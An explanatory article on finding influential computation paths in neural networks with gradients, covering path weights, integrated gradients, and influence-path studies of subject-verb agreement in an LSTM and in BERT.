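# Finding the most influential computation paths in a neural network with gradients

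## What is a path through a neural network, and how strong is it?

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Each intermediate result feeds several later ones, so each input number reaches the output along many paths. Finding the paths that contribute most to a given output is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The basic tool for finding these paths is the derivative, the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. The gradient consists of the derivatives of the output with respect to all the inputs.

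Gradients are easy to obtain because networks are trained with them and standard software computes them quickly. Researchers have long used them to find which words in a sentence or pixels in an image affect a network's output. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, observe that most of these methods give little insight into how the gradient passes through the network's components. The chain rule of calculus provides this detail by splitting the gradient into one contribution for each path through the network. The size of that contribution is the path's strength.

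### The graph and the numbers on its arrows

A computation graph shows how a function is computed. Its nodes are values (the inputs, every intermediate result, and the output), and an arrow runs from each value to every value that depends on it directly. The graph has no loops. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that a computer can calculate a node once it has the values of the nodes that feed it. It can therefore fill in the whole graph in one sweep from the inputs to the output.

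Du and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y. Besides the inputs x and y, the graph has nodes a = e^x, b = x − y and c = b·y, and the output f = a + c. At x = 5 and y = 1, b and c are both 4, a is about 148.4 and the output is about 152.4.

Every arrow has a local derivative, which is how much the node at its head changes per unit of change in the node at its tail when the head's other inputs stay fixed. The local derivative is 1 for a sum and the other factor for a product, so the arrow from y to c has local derivative b.

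| Arrow | Local derivative | Value at x = 5, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x → a | e^x | 148.4 |
| x → b | 1 | 1 |
| y → b | −1 | −1 |
| b → c | y | 1 |
| y → c | b | 4 |
| a → f | 1 | 1 |
| c → f | 1 | 1 |

The gradient graph is the computation graph with these numbers written on its arrows. It holds for only one input, because several of the numbers change at another x and y, though the arrows stay the same.

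A path is a series of arrows from a starting node to the output, and its path weight is the product of the local derivatives along it. Two paths lead from y to f. One goes through the subtraction, y → b → c → f, and has weight −1 × 1 × 1 = −1. The other goes straight to the product, y → c → f, and has weight 4 × 1 = 4. If y increases by a tiny amount h, b falls by h, which lowers the product by h, while the increase in the factor y raises the product by 4h. The net increase is 3h, which matches the derivative of f with respect to y, x − 2y = 3.

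That the two weights add up to the gradient is an instance of a general result, which Du and colleagues credit to a 1974 paper by Friedrich Bauer on computational graphs and rounding error. For any node v and output f,

df/dv = Σ (over all paths p from v to f) Π (over all arrows j → k in p) dk/dj.

The derivative is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the local derivatives along each path. This follows from applying the chain rule repeatedly. The derivative of the output with respect to v is a sum over the arrows that leave v, where each term is the arrow's local derivative times the derivative of the output with respect to the node the arrow points to. We replace that last factor with its own sum, repeat until every term has reached the output, and multiply out the brackets. Each remaining term is then the product of the local derivatives along one path.

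A researcher cannot tell from the gradient alone which path weights were added to produce it. A gradient of 3 could come from one path of weight 3, from two paths of weights 4 and −1, as here, or from a thousand small paths, none of which matters much. At x = 2 and y = 1, the two weights are +1 and −1, so they cancel and the gradient is zero, which is a problem for the idea of a strongest path. At x = 5 and y = 1, the top gradient path, the one with the largest weight, is clearly the direct route to the product.

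Which path is largest can depend on whether we compare signed weights or absolute values. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the direct path has weight −0.5 and the path through the subtraction has weight −1. The direct path therefore has the larger signed weight, but the path through the subtraction has the larger absolute value. Du and colleagues use signed weights, which pick out the path with the most positive effect, and mention absolute values as a variant.

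Path weights also depend, less obviously, on how the function is written as a graph. The same function can be written e^x + xy − y², and then the paths from y run through xy, with weight 5, and through y², with weight −2. The sum is still 3, but neither path existed in the other graph. A claim about a strongest path therefore means little unless it specifies the graph. This dependence is useful for studying how one trained network computes its output, but the researcher still has to decide how finely to divide the network into nodes. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, use two graphs of one network, a coarse one whose nodes are whole vectors and a fine one whose nodes are single numbers. They note that the choice doesn't affect the model's computation but changes the paths and the size of each path's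 share.

### Path weights and path counts in a real network

In an ordinary layer, each unit j adds up its inputs with learned weights, z_j = Σ w_ji·x_i + b_j, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the total. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the weight of a path as the product of the local derivatives along it. The local derivative from unit i to unit j is w_ji·g′(z_j), the learned weight times the slope of g at z_j. With the common nonlinearity ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the slope is 0 or 1. The path weight is then the product of the learned weights if every unit along the path is active, and zero otherwise.

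Ancona and colleagues restrict their version of the formula to networks in which no unit multiplies two computed values. Bauer's sum also applies to networks with such multiplications, such as the one at node c = b·y above. This matters for language models because attention, their central mechanism, uses many of them.

The number of paths is the practical obstacle. Suppose a network has six hidden layers of 512 units, and every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A path from one input to the output can go through any of the 512 units in each layer, so there are 512^6, or about 18 quadrillion, such paths. Each additional layer multiplies that number by 512. The number of arrows grows only linearly with the number of layers, and this network has about 1.3 million.

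Training would be impossible if software had to evaluate Bauer's sum term by term. *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* (2020) describes the direct sum as naive, because it makes no use of the structure the paths share. Thousands of paths end in the same stretch of arrows, and there is no need to multiply that stretch out thousands of times. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, starts at the output and works backwards, storing at each node the total over all the routes from there to the end, so that it deals with each arrow once. What comes out is the total, though, and the individual paths are gone. (A modified backward pass can keep hold of the strongest one instead.)

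### The Transformer layer

Most of these networks are Transformers, the design behind current language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called its hidden state. Each layer updates every hidden state in two steps.

The attention step moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, and a better match gets a larger attention weight. The token's result is the sum of those tokens' values, each multiplied by its attention weight. A layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called an attention head.

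The feed-forward step then processes each token separately, using a small network of the kind described above. Each of the two steps has a skip connection, which adds the step's unchanged input to its output.

In the network's graph, the hidden state entering a layer branches to the queries, keys, values and skip connection. The skip connection copies the hidden state, which has a local derivative of exactly 1, apart from a rescaling operation that Transformers add around each step. A path can therefore run along skip connections through many layers without losing strength. A path through a token's value carries a change in the content that other tokens receive from it. A path through its key carries a change in how much weight that content gets in the other tokens' sums, and a path through its query carries a change in how the token weights everything it receives.

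Queries, skip connections and feed-forward steps all stay at one token's position, so influence can move from one token to another only through an attention key or value. Any path from an early word to a prediction at a later position must therefore go through attention at least once.

Skip connections also increase the number of paths, because a path can go either through a step or around it. Even in a graph that shows a single token and treats each step as one node, a network with twelve layers of two steps each has 2^24 paths, or nearly 17 million. Including separate attention heads, other tokens or individual numbers in the graph adds more.

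### One number to explain, and one task

A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, but a path has to end at a single number, so the researcher must choose what to explain. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls the chosen number the quantity of interest and shows how much the choice matters. To learn why an image network labels a picture "sports car", one can trace the score for that label, but to learn why it prefers "sports car" to "convertible", one traces the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. Wheels and doors could help explain the label, but not the preference. In the paper's experiment, the internal unit with the most influence on the difference responded, in most pictures, to the part of the image that showed the car's top.

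Early work on paths in language models used English subject-verb agreement as its test case. The model is given a sentence up to the verb, or with the verb blanked out, and should assign a higher score to the verb form that matches the subject. The quantity of interest is the score of the correct form minus the score of the wrong one, for instance "is" minus "are". Du and colleagues use the difference of log probabilities, which is the same if the model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, because the normalising term cancels.

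The subtraction also removes many effects unrelated to grammar. For example, a word that makes every verb more likely at the blank, whether singular or plural, raises both scores and leaves their difference roughly unchanged.

The task goes back to work by Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg in 2016, and it is difficult because other nouns can come between the subject and the verb. In an example from Du and colleagues, the subject phrase is "all the other albums produced by this band", and the verb should be "have", to agree with "albums". A model that went by the nearest noun, the singular "band", would choose "has". An intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's is called an attractor. If its number matches the subject's, Lu and colleagues call it a helpful noun, although it doesn't determine the verb's form either.

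This makes agreement a convenient way to test path tracing. The right answer depends on one property of one word, so a path has a definite place to start and a definite numerical value to end at. The test is also narrow, and a path that carries grammatical number might not carry anything else.

### Sensitivity and attribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. This is different from how much of the output is due to that input, though the two are easy to confuse.

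Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between derivatives and attributions with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds 1.05 euros to the final capital if put into the first investment and 10 euros if put into the second. If the investor puts 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 euros to the final capital and the second contributes 10,000. These contributions are attributions. Each is the derivative multiplied by the change in the input, here from zero to the sum invested. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue for the same distinction in models of text, using the terms sensitivity and saliency. They point out that a model may be highly sensitive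 to the input at some position in a sentence even though the word there had little to do with the prediction.

Multiplying the derivative by the change in input gives only an approximate attribution for curved functions. In the function f above, if x stays at 5 and y rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 4. The derivative at y = 1 is 3, so the attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. This is too small because the slope was steeper at lower values of y, starting at 5 when y = 0.

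A gradient-based estimate can be completely wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-unit network, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 until x reaches 1, then stays flat. The derivative at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient method assigns x no contribution, even though x alone caused the output to change.

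Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to average the derivative over the whole way from a neutral starting input, the baseline x′, to the actual input x, and to multiply the average by the change:

attribution of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α runs from 0 to 1, the network receives a series of blends between the baseline and the input. In the one-unit example, the derivative is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives 1, which is correct. For f, the derivative with respect to y falls evenly from 5 to 3, so its average is 4, which is also correct. Both results reflect completeness, the property that the attributions of all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

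Completeness guarantees that the contributions add up to the change in output from a baseline, which somebody has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies an early Transformer that fills in missing words, and uses the vector for the blank as the baseline, on the view that a blank is a word without information. The earlier agreement study by Lu and colleagues replaces the subject's vector with the midpoint between its singular and plural forms, such as halfway between "boy" and "boys", so that only grammatical number changes between the baseline and the real sentence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that they all rely on assumptions of this kind, and that a ranking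 of inputs is incomplete without its baseline.

### Averages over inputs, and two meanings of "path"

Distributional influence, which Leino and colleagues introduced together with the quantity of interest, generalises the averaging step. The researcher chooses a quantity of interest q and a distribution of inputs D, then averages the derivative of q over inputs from D. If D is a single input, the result is the plain gradient. If D is all pictures of cats, the result describes how the network treats cats in general. If D is uniform over the blends between a baseline and an input, the result is the average gradient used in integrated gradients, and multiplying it by the change in the input gives the attribution. Leino and colleagues also cut the network at a chosen layer and measure the influence of the units there by taking the derivative with respect to them instead of the input.

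Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, each term of Bauer's formula can be averaged separately. Lu and colleagues define the influence of a path as the average of its path weight over D. For the function f, with x at 5 and y running from 0 to 1, the path through the subtraction has weight −y, which averages −0.5, and the direct path has weight 5 − y, which averages 4.5. They add up to 4, the true change in the output. At the end point alone, where y is 1, the weights are −1 and 4. The direct path is stronger by both measures here, but the rankings can differ, because a path that is strongest at one input can be weak over most of the range.

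The literature on gradients uses "path" in two senses, sometimes in the same formula. The path in integrated gradients runs through input space. Each point on it is a complete input, like a slightly different sentence or picture, which the network processes through all its internal routes at once. The paths in Sarpong and Commey's "path methods" are of this kind. A path in the gradient graph is a series of components inside the network, for one input. In the last example, the line from y = 0 to y = 1 is a path in input space, and y → c → f is a path through the graph.

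Integrated gradients cannot replace a search through the graph. Sundararajan and colleagues require that any two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently, and they designed their method to meet this requirement. It gives identical results for e^x + (x − y)y and e^x + xy − y², although the two computations share no path from y.

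## What did listing every path in a small language model show?

In a small enough network, researchers can calculate the influence of every path and rank the paths. Lu and colleagues did this in their 2020 study of subject-verb agreement, using a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design for language models before the Transformer. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained the network in 2018 to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, with no special training on agreement. The test sentences came from Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues' earlier study of the same network, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), in which they switched off its units one at a time.

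### Gates, cell states and sixteen paths

An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time. Each layer has a memory, called the cell state, which passes from one word to the next. This network has two layers, and each cell state is a vector of 650 numbers. At word t, a layer updates its cell state c and produces an output, the hidden state h:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

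The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector c̃_t is the candidate, the new content that might enter the cell state, and its entries lie between −1 and 1. The other three vectors are gates, with entries between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. The layer computes the candidate and the gates from its current input and its previous hidden state. The first layer's hidden state is the second layer's input, and the second layer's hidden state determines the scores for the next word.

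The local derivative along the direct path from one cell state to the next is the value of the forget gate. When that value is close to 1, influence passes from word to word at almost full strength, much as it does along a Transformer's skip connection.

A change in the subject's vector can pass through a layer by altering the candidate, the input gate or the forget gate, which all feed the cell state, or the output gate, which feeds the hidden state directly. With two layers, these four routes give 4 × 4 = 16 paths when the verb comes straight after the subject. Each word between the subject and the verb adds another round of updates, and the number of paths rises to 6,946 with three such words and 41,561 with four.

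These counts are for the gate-level graph, the coarser of Lu and colleagues' two graphs. Its local derivatives are matrices, and a path's weight is the matrix product of the derivatives along it. The finer, neuron-level graph has far more paths.

### Measuring the influence of grammatical number

Lu and colleagues start from the conservation requirement that the influences of all the paths from an input to the output add up to the influence of that input. Without this requirement, a path's influence couldn't be treated as a share of the total, because some influence might be missing or counted twice. The requirement doesn't determine the shares, since dividing the total equally among the paths would also satisfy it. The chain rule satisfies it too, and gives each path an influence equal to its path weight averaged over a distribution D of inputs.

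The choice of D restricts the measurement to grammatical number. For the subject "boys", the inputs run in a straight line from the number-neutral midpoint between "boy" and "boys" to the vector for "boys". Subtracting the midpoint from the vector for "boys" cancels whatever the two words have in common. What remains should be mostly number, given earlier evidence that adding and subtracting word vectors roughly preserves meaning. As in integrated gradients, Lu and colleagues multiply the averaged derivatives by this difference. One weakness is that the midpoint usually isn't the vector for any English word, so the network did not receive it as input during training.

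The quantity of interest is again the difference between the two verb forms' scores. In preliminary experiments, Lu and colleagues also compared the scores of all words that had the correct grammatical number with the scores of those that had the wrong one, and the results did not change meaningfully.

### The primary path

The same path, which Lu and colleagues call the primary path, had the largest positive influence in every type of sentence. While the network processes the subject, the path enters the first layer through the candidate, goes on to that layer's cell state and hidden state, and enters the second layer through the candidate there. It then stays in the second layer's cell state until the network predicts the verb. It never goes through a gate. The words between the subject and the verb affect only the factors that scale the path: the forget gates along the way and, at the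 step from the cell state to the hidden state, the output gate and the slope of tanh.

| Words before the verb | Number of paths | Primary path's share, singular subject | Primary path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| the boy near the car | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| the boy near the car kindly | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

The shares are fractions of the total positive influence, averaged over sentences. In the longest sentences, the primary path has about 3% of the influence, which is over a thousand times the 0.0024% that each of the 41,561 paths would have if they shared it equally. With 16 paths and a singular subject, the primary path has only about seven times an equal share. But the other paths carry 97% of the positive influence in the longest sentences, which makes it hard to accept the authors' description of those paths' overall contribution as insignificant.

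Negative influence also complicates the comparison, because conservation applies to the net total, after positive and negative paths have partly cancelled. If the positive paths added up to 100 and the negative ones to −95, a path with 3% of the positive influence would equal 60% of the net effect. We therefore can't use a path's share of the positive total alone to work out how much of the final preference for the right verb depends on it.

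The primary path is the strongest on average, but not in every sentence. With a singular subject, it had more influence than practically every other path in practically every sentence. With a plural subject, it had more influence than a randomly chosen path in a randomly chosen sentence 91% to 93% of the time. In the sentences with 6,946 paths, roughly 600 paths therefore outranked it on average, though a few sentences in which it ranked very low could account for much of that.

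Lu and colleagues suggest that plural subjects need a less concentrated signal because plural verb forms are more common in English, which might make them the network's default. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) had found the opposite default in the same LSTM. Its method uses no gradients and instead splits each internal value into the part that comes from a chosen source and the rest. With only the part from the fixed offsets in the gates, the network almost always ranked the singular verb higher. It was right in 99% of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and in none like "the boys near the car". Yet the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent in the training text, so their frequency doesn't explain the difference in shares.

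### Two neurons out of 650

Lu and colleagues then divided part of the primary path into single neurons. They chose the stretch along the second layer's cell state because each number in a cell state directly feeds only the same number at the next word, so the stretch splits into 650 paths, one for each neuron. Two of them, neurons 125 and 337, ranked at or near the top in every type of sentence.

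Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two neurons, which they number 776 and 988, by setting one unit at a time to zero. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car" fell from 92% to 48%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars" fell from 87% to 54%. These were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences to about chance. The earlier study used no derivatives, so its agreement with the ranking by derivatives is good evidence that the ranking found components the network uses.

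The two studies differ on what the neurons do. Removing unit 776 did serious damage only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Lu and colleagues found both neurons influential for both numbers. They suspect that zero, the value ablation gives these units, isn't neutral for them, which would distort the ablation results. Both findings could also be correct. The singular unit's input gate opens mainly for singular subjects, so after a plural subject the unit may hold little that ablation could remove. Changing a number-neutral subject to a plural one could still alter the unit's value, and the path measurement would count this as influence.

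They also disagree about short sentences. Lu and colleagues conclude that these two neurons are the only important ones even when the verb directly follows the subject. In the ablation study, removing either neuron alone did little harm to accuracy on such sentences, while removing ten other units that track the most recent noun lowered it significantly. The ablation evidence is more convincing here, because the neuron ranking covers only the primary path. That path has less than half of the positive influence in short sentences, so the ranking can't rule out important neurons on other paths.

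### Attractors take the same route

The same measurement works for the noun between the subject and the verb, with the neutral vector halfway between, say, "car" and "cars". This noun's strongest path follows the same sequence of components as the subject's, but it starts at a later word and has less influence. The sign of that influence usually depends on whether the two nouns match in number. The intervening noun favoured the correct verb in only 6% of sentences like "the boys near the car", compared with 95% of sentences like "the boys near the cars".

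The attractor adds a negative contribution of its own but doesn't appear to weaken the subject's path, whose share of the positive influence is the same with an attractor as with a helpful noun. If this is right, the network gets the verb wrong when the influence of the attractor and the other surrounding words outweighs the subject's.

### Keeping and removing the paths

To check these conclusions, Lu and colleagues ran the network with some of its gates and candidates fixed at their averages over all the sentences. They used averages because a gate set to zero would block everything that passes through it. To keep only the subject's primary path, they fixed every gate and candidate except the two candidates at the subject, one in each layer. To remove the path, they fixed only those two candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs in the nounPP sentences, which have a prepositional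 phrase after the subject.

| Version of the network | boy … car | boy … cars | boys … car | boys … cars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 74 | 80 | 97 | 87 |
| Only the subject's path kept | 71 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Subject's path removed | 77 | 36 | 24 | 66 | 51 |
| Intervening noun's path removed | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 93 |

Lakretz and colleagues report higher accuracies for the original network on the same sentences (99%, 87%, 92% and 99%), so the percentages in the table are best compared with one another.

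Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The original network scores 37 percentage points above that, and the subject's path alone preserves 20 of those points, which is a lot for one path out of 6,946. Lu and colleagues conclude that the primary paths account for most of the network's handling of agreement, but "about half" fits the numbers better. In the sentences with an extra adverb, the subject's path preserves only 19 of 46 points.

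Without the subject's path, accuracy averages 51%. The network tends to follow the other noun rather than choose at random, so it is right in most sentences where the nouns match and wrong in most where they don't. Fixing the two candidates blocks all 2,152 paths that go through either of them, nearly a third of the total. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the network depends on the candidates at the subject, but not how much it depends on the primary path in particular.

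Removing the intervening noun's path raises accuracy from 74% to 94% for singular subjects with an attractor and from 80% to 92% for plural ones. This supports the explanation of attractor errors. When both nouns are plural, accuracy falls from 97% to 91%, as expected if the network had been getting some help from the grammatically irrelevant noun.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) also found agreement concentrated in a few components of a Transformer. They traced most of the agreement behaviour of the language model pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Fixing these at their average values reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 78%. Replacing their values with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to the model's preference on that sentence.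 Yao and colleagues don't regard these components as the complete mechanism, because other neurons and another head also carry grammatical number.

### Longer sentences

The LSTM results come from sentences with at most four words between the subject and the verb. Lu and colleagues expect the primary path's share to keep shrinking in longer sentences, until no path stands out and the network handles grammatical number mostly by heuristics. Listing paths soon becomes an impractical way to test this because, as they point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the context. Adding the fourth intervening word multiplied the number of paths by six. With ten such words, the same graph has about 1.1 billion paths, even without dividing the vectors into neurons. In their later study of BERT, they stopped ranking every path because the approach doesn't scale to a model of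 that size.

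## How can strong paths be searched for when there are too many to list?

In their study of BERT, Lu and colleagues chose a few nodes and calculated the combined influence of every path that passes through all of them. Adding nodes shrinks this group of paths until only one is left. The search takes few calculations, even in a network with billions of paths, but it can miss the strongest one.

### Influence patterns

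An influence pattern is a sequence of nodes, π = [π₀, π₁, …, πₙ], that represents all the paths passing through those nodes in that order, whatever route they take in between. A pattern represents every path between a source and an output if it names only those two nodes, and a single path if it names every node along the way. An early version of the work, *Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models* (2020), called these sequences multi-partite patterns.

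The influence of a pattern is the sum of the influences of its paths, each averaged over a distribution D of inputs as in the LSTM study. The sum can have millions of terms, but the chain rule gives the same total in a much shorter form:

I(x, π) = average over z from D(x) of Π (over i = 1, …, n) ∂πᵢ(z)/∂πᵢ₋₁(z).

Each factor is the derivative of one node in the pattern with respect to the node before it. By Bauer's formula, this derivative is the sum over all routes between the two nodes, and backpropagation can calculate it without listing each route.

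The short form works because multiplication distributes over addition. Suppose two routes lead from the source to a middle node, with weights 2 and 3, and three routes lead from there to the output, with weights 4, −1 and 5. Multiplying the weights along each of the six complete paths gives 8, −2, 10, 12, −3 and 15, which add up to 40. Adding the weights in each stretch first and then multiplying the two sums gives (2 + 3) × (4 − 1 + 5), which is also 40. With a thousand routes in each stretch, the long sum would have a million terms, while the short form would still need only one multiplication.

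The product has to be calculated before averaging, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. For BERT, Lu and colleagues calculated the product at 50 blends of the blank and the actual words, then averaged the results.

### Guided pattern refinement

The search algorithm, guided pattern refinement, starts from a source word and adds one node at a time. It first uses a coarse graph, the embedding-level graph, with one node for each token's hidden state in each layer. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so any token's hidden state can affect any other token's in the next layer. If a sentence has eleven tokens and a path can go through any of them in each of six layers, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, paths from one word.

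Take the sentence "the author that the guard likes ___ young", where BERT has to choose between "is" and "are", and suppose we want to know how "author" affects the choice. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a pattern that contains only the vector for "author".
2. For each token, form a candidate pattern by adding that token's hidden state in the first layer. Calculate the influence of all the paths that run from "author" through the added node and on to the output by any route.
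3. Keep the candidate with the most influence. The published pseudocode compares signed influences, so it keeps the most positive one.
4. Repeat this for the next layer, with the nodes chosen so far held fixed, until one layer is left.
5. Add the blank's last hidden state, from which BERT makes its prediction, and then the output.

With eleven tokens and six free layers, this takes 66 calculations of pattern influence instead of 1.8 million.

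The pattern now specifies a token in every layer, but it doesn't show how the influence gets from one hidden state to the next. A second round of the search therefore uses a finer, attention-level graph, which has separate nodes for attention heads and skip connections. For each step of the pattern, the algorithm compares the heads that connect the two hidden states and, if the pattern stays at the same token, the skip connection. It inserts whichever carries the most influence, which produces a single path through the attention-level graph.

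On one graphics card, both rounds together took about half a minute per sentence for the grammar tasks and about a minute for film reviews.

### How the search can miss the strongest path

Guided pattern refinement is a greedy algorithm. It takes the option with the highest total weight at each step and never goes back, so it can miss the strongest path. Suppose the first layer has two nodes, A and B. Two paths go through A, each with a weight of 0.6, and one path goes through B, with a weight of 1.0. The search compares the totals, 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, and picks A. It then picks one of A's two paths and ends with a weight of 0.6 instead of 1.0.

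Negative weights can hide a strong path even more thoroughly. If a node has one path of weight 1.5 and another of −1.4, its total is only 0.1, so the search would rank it below a node with a single path of weight 0.2.

More influence goes through A than through B, so a greedy choice isn't always a mistake. But the search can miss the single strongest path because it ranks nodes by their total influence at every step before the last.

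Lu and colleagues considered dynamic programming, which builds the best path to each node from the best paths to earlier nodes. They note that it works for plain gradients, which Du and colleagues later used for an exact search. They also note that it fails for pattern influence because of the average over inputs. For example, suppose D contains two inputs, and two routes lead to the same node. The first route has weight 3 at one input and 0 at the other, for an average of 1.5. The second has weight 1 at both, for an average of 1. Dynamic programming would discard the second route because its average is lower. But if the rest of the path has weight 0 at the first input and 2 at the second, the complete path has an average weight of 0 with the first route and 1 with the second.

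The search isn't guaranteed to find the best path, so Lu and colleagues compared its results with random alternatives. They took 100 patterns it found in one of the agreement tasks and 100 from the film reviews, and compared each with 1,000 random patterns. In the agreement task, the search's patterns had more influence than an average of 999.96 of the 1,000 random ones at the embedding level, and more than all of them at the attention level. In the film reviews, the search's patterns had more influence than all 1,000 at both levels.

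The search is therefore far better than chance, but the comparison is only weak evidence that it finds the strongest path. An average of 999.96 means that about four random patterns in 100,000 did better. At that rate, a graph with a million paths would have about 40 stronger than the one the search found. At the attention level, where the graphs have at least 10¹¹ paths, millions of better paths could exist even if a sample of 100,000 contained none.

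Lu and colleagues also report p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less, assuming that the influences of random patterns follow a normal distribution. That assumption is doubtful for products of many derivatives, which tend to be mostly near zero, with a few very large values.

Keeping more than one candidate makes greedy search safer. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, work backwards from the output of a language model and extend every partial path whose effect exceeds a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 would keep both A and B and find the path of weight 1.0. The search would still drop the node with paths of 1.5 and −1.4, because it assumes that a complete path has at most the effect of the partial path it extends. They measure effect by removing what a path passes on at each node and recalculating the next node, rather than by taking a derivative.

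The drawback is a larger search. On a task in which GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, must complete a sentence with the right name, the method recovered 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the connections in an explanation that other researchers worked out by hand. In a benchmark of such methods, it scored 2.24 on this task, close to the best score of 2.30. For the larger model Qwen-2.5, it scored only 0.35, compared with 0.28 for a random selection and 1.63 for the best method. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few of the larger model's paths.

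### What the search found in BERT

The BERT experiments, published in 2021, covered three kinds of task. Four sets of sentences tested subject-verb agreement. Each set put two nouns in a different structure, such as "the author next to the guard" or "the author that likes the guard". Two more sets tested reflexive pronouns by having BERT choose between "himself" and "themselves" or between "himself" and "herself". In the last task, BERT classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

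Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes that the second round of the search added to the patterns. So a word's influence mostly stayed at one token's position from layer to layer, and only occasionally moved to another through an attention head. This was partly expected, because one attention step is enough to carry influence from the subject to the blank.

The search also favours skip connections because it compares the skip connection with each attention head separately. If the skip connection carries 0.3 and each of eight heads carries 0.1, the search chooses the skip connection, although the heads together carry 0.8. The 75.4% figure is a share of the nodes on the chosen paths, and the share of all influence that passes through skip connections could be quite different.

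On the grammar tasks, the patterns carried about 30% of the influence at the embedding level and 14% to 21% at the attention level. The embedding-level graph has at least 10⁶ paths and the attention-level graph at least 10¹¹, so even 14% is over ten billion times the share an attention-level path would have if all paths had equal influence. Still, most of the influence ran outside the patterns, as it ran outside the primary path in the LSTM.

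The patterns also revealed some grammatical errors. The words "that" and "across" have no grammatical number in these sentences, but they sometimes acted as attractors and pushed BERT towards the wrong verb form. Patterns varied more from sentence to sentence in tasks where BERT did worse, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that consistent patterns are associated with good performance.

### Keeping only the patterns

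To test whether the patterns were enough for BERT to do its tasks, Lu and colleagues kept the nodes on patterns with positive influence and replaced the values of the others with neutral ones. They compared the accuracy of this reduced model with that of models that kept nodes chosen in other ways:

- **Random:** nodes chosen at random, averaged over 50 runs.
- **Attention:** the path with the largest product of attention weights, averaged over the heads in each layer. An adjustment gives half the weight at each step to staying at the same token, to allow for the skip connection.
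- **Internal influence:** the nodes with the largest distributional influence (average derivative) on the output, which ignores how the source word affects the node.
- **Conductance:** the nodes through which the most influence flows from the input to the output. This is the same as the influence of a pattern with one node between the source and the output, but each layer's node is chosen without regard to the others.

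The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The column for verbs is the mean of the four agreement tasks.

| Nodes kept | Verbs | Reflexives, number | Reflexives, gender | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original BERT) | 99 | 83 | 73 | 92 |
| Patterns, embedding level | 98 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Conductance | 91 | 71 | 95 | 94 |
| Internal influence | 61 | 68 | 50 | 49 |
| Attention | 57 | 56 | 65 | 47 |
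| Random, embedding level | 56 | 55 | 56 | 52 |
| Patterns, attention level | 63 | 78 | 89 | 86 |
| Random, attention level | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Nodes chosen by attention weights were hardly better than random ones, which is evidence against reading a path of influence directly off the attention weights, at least for these tasks. Conductance did much better, usually scoring within about ten points of the patterns. So most of the benefit came from measuring influence from the input through to the output, and choosing the nodes as a connected sequence added a smaller improvement. The exception is number agreement in reflexives, where the patterns scored 98% and conductance 71%.

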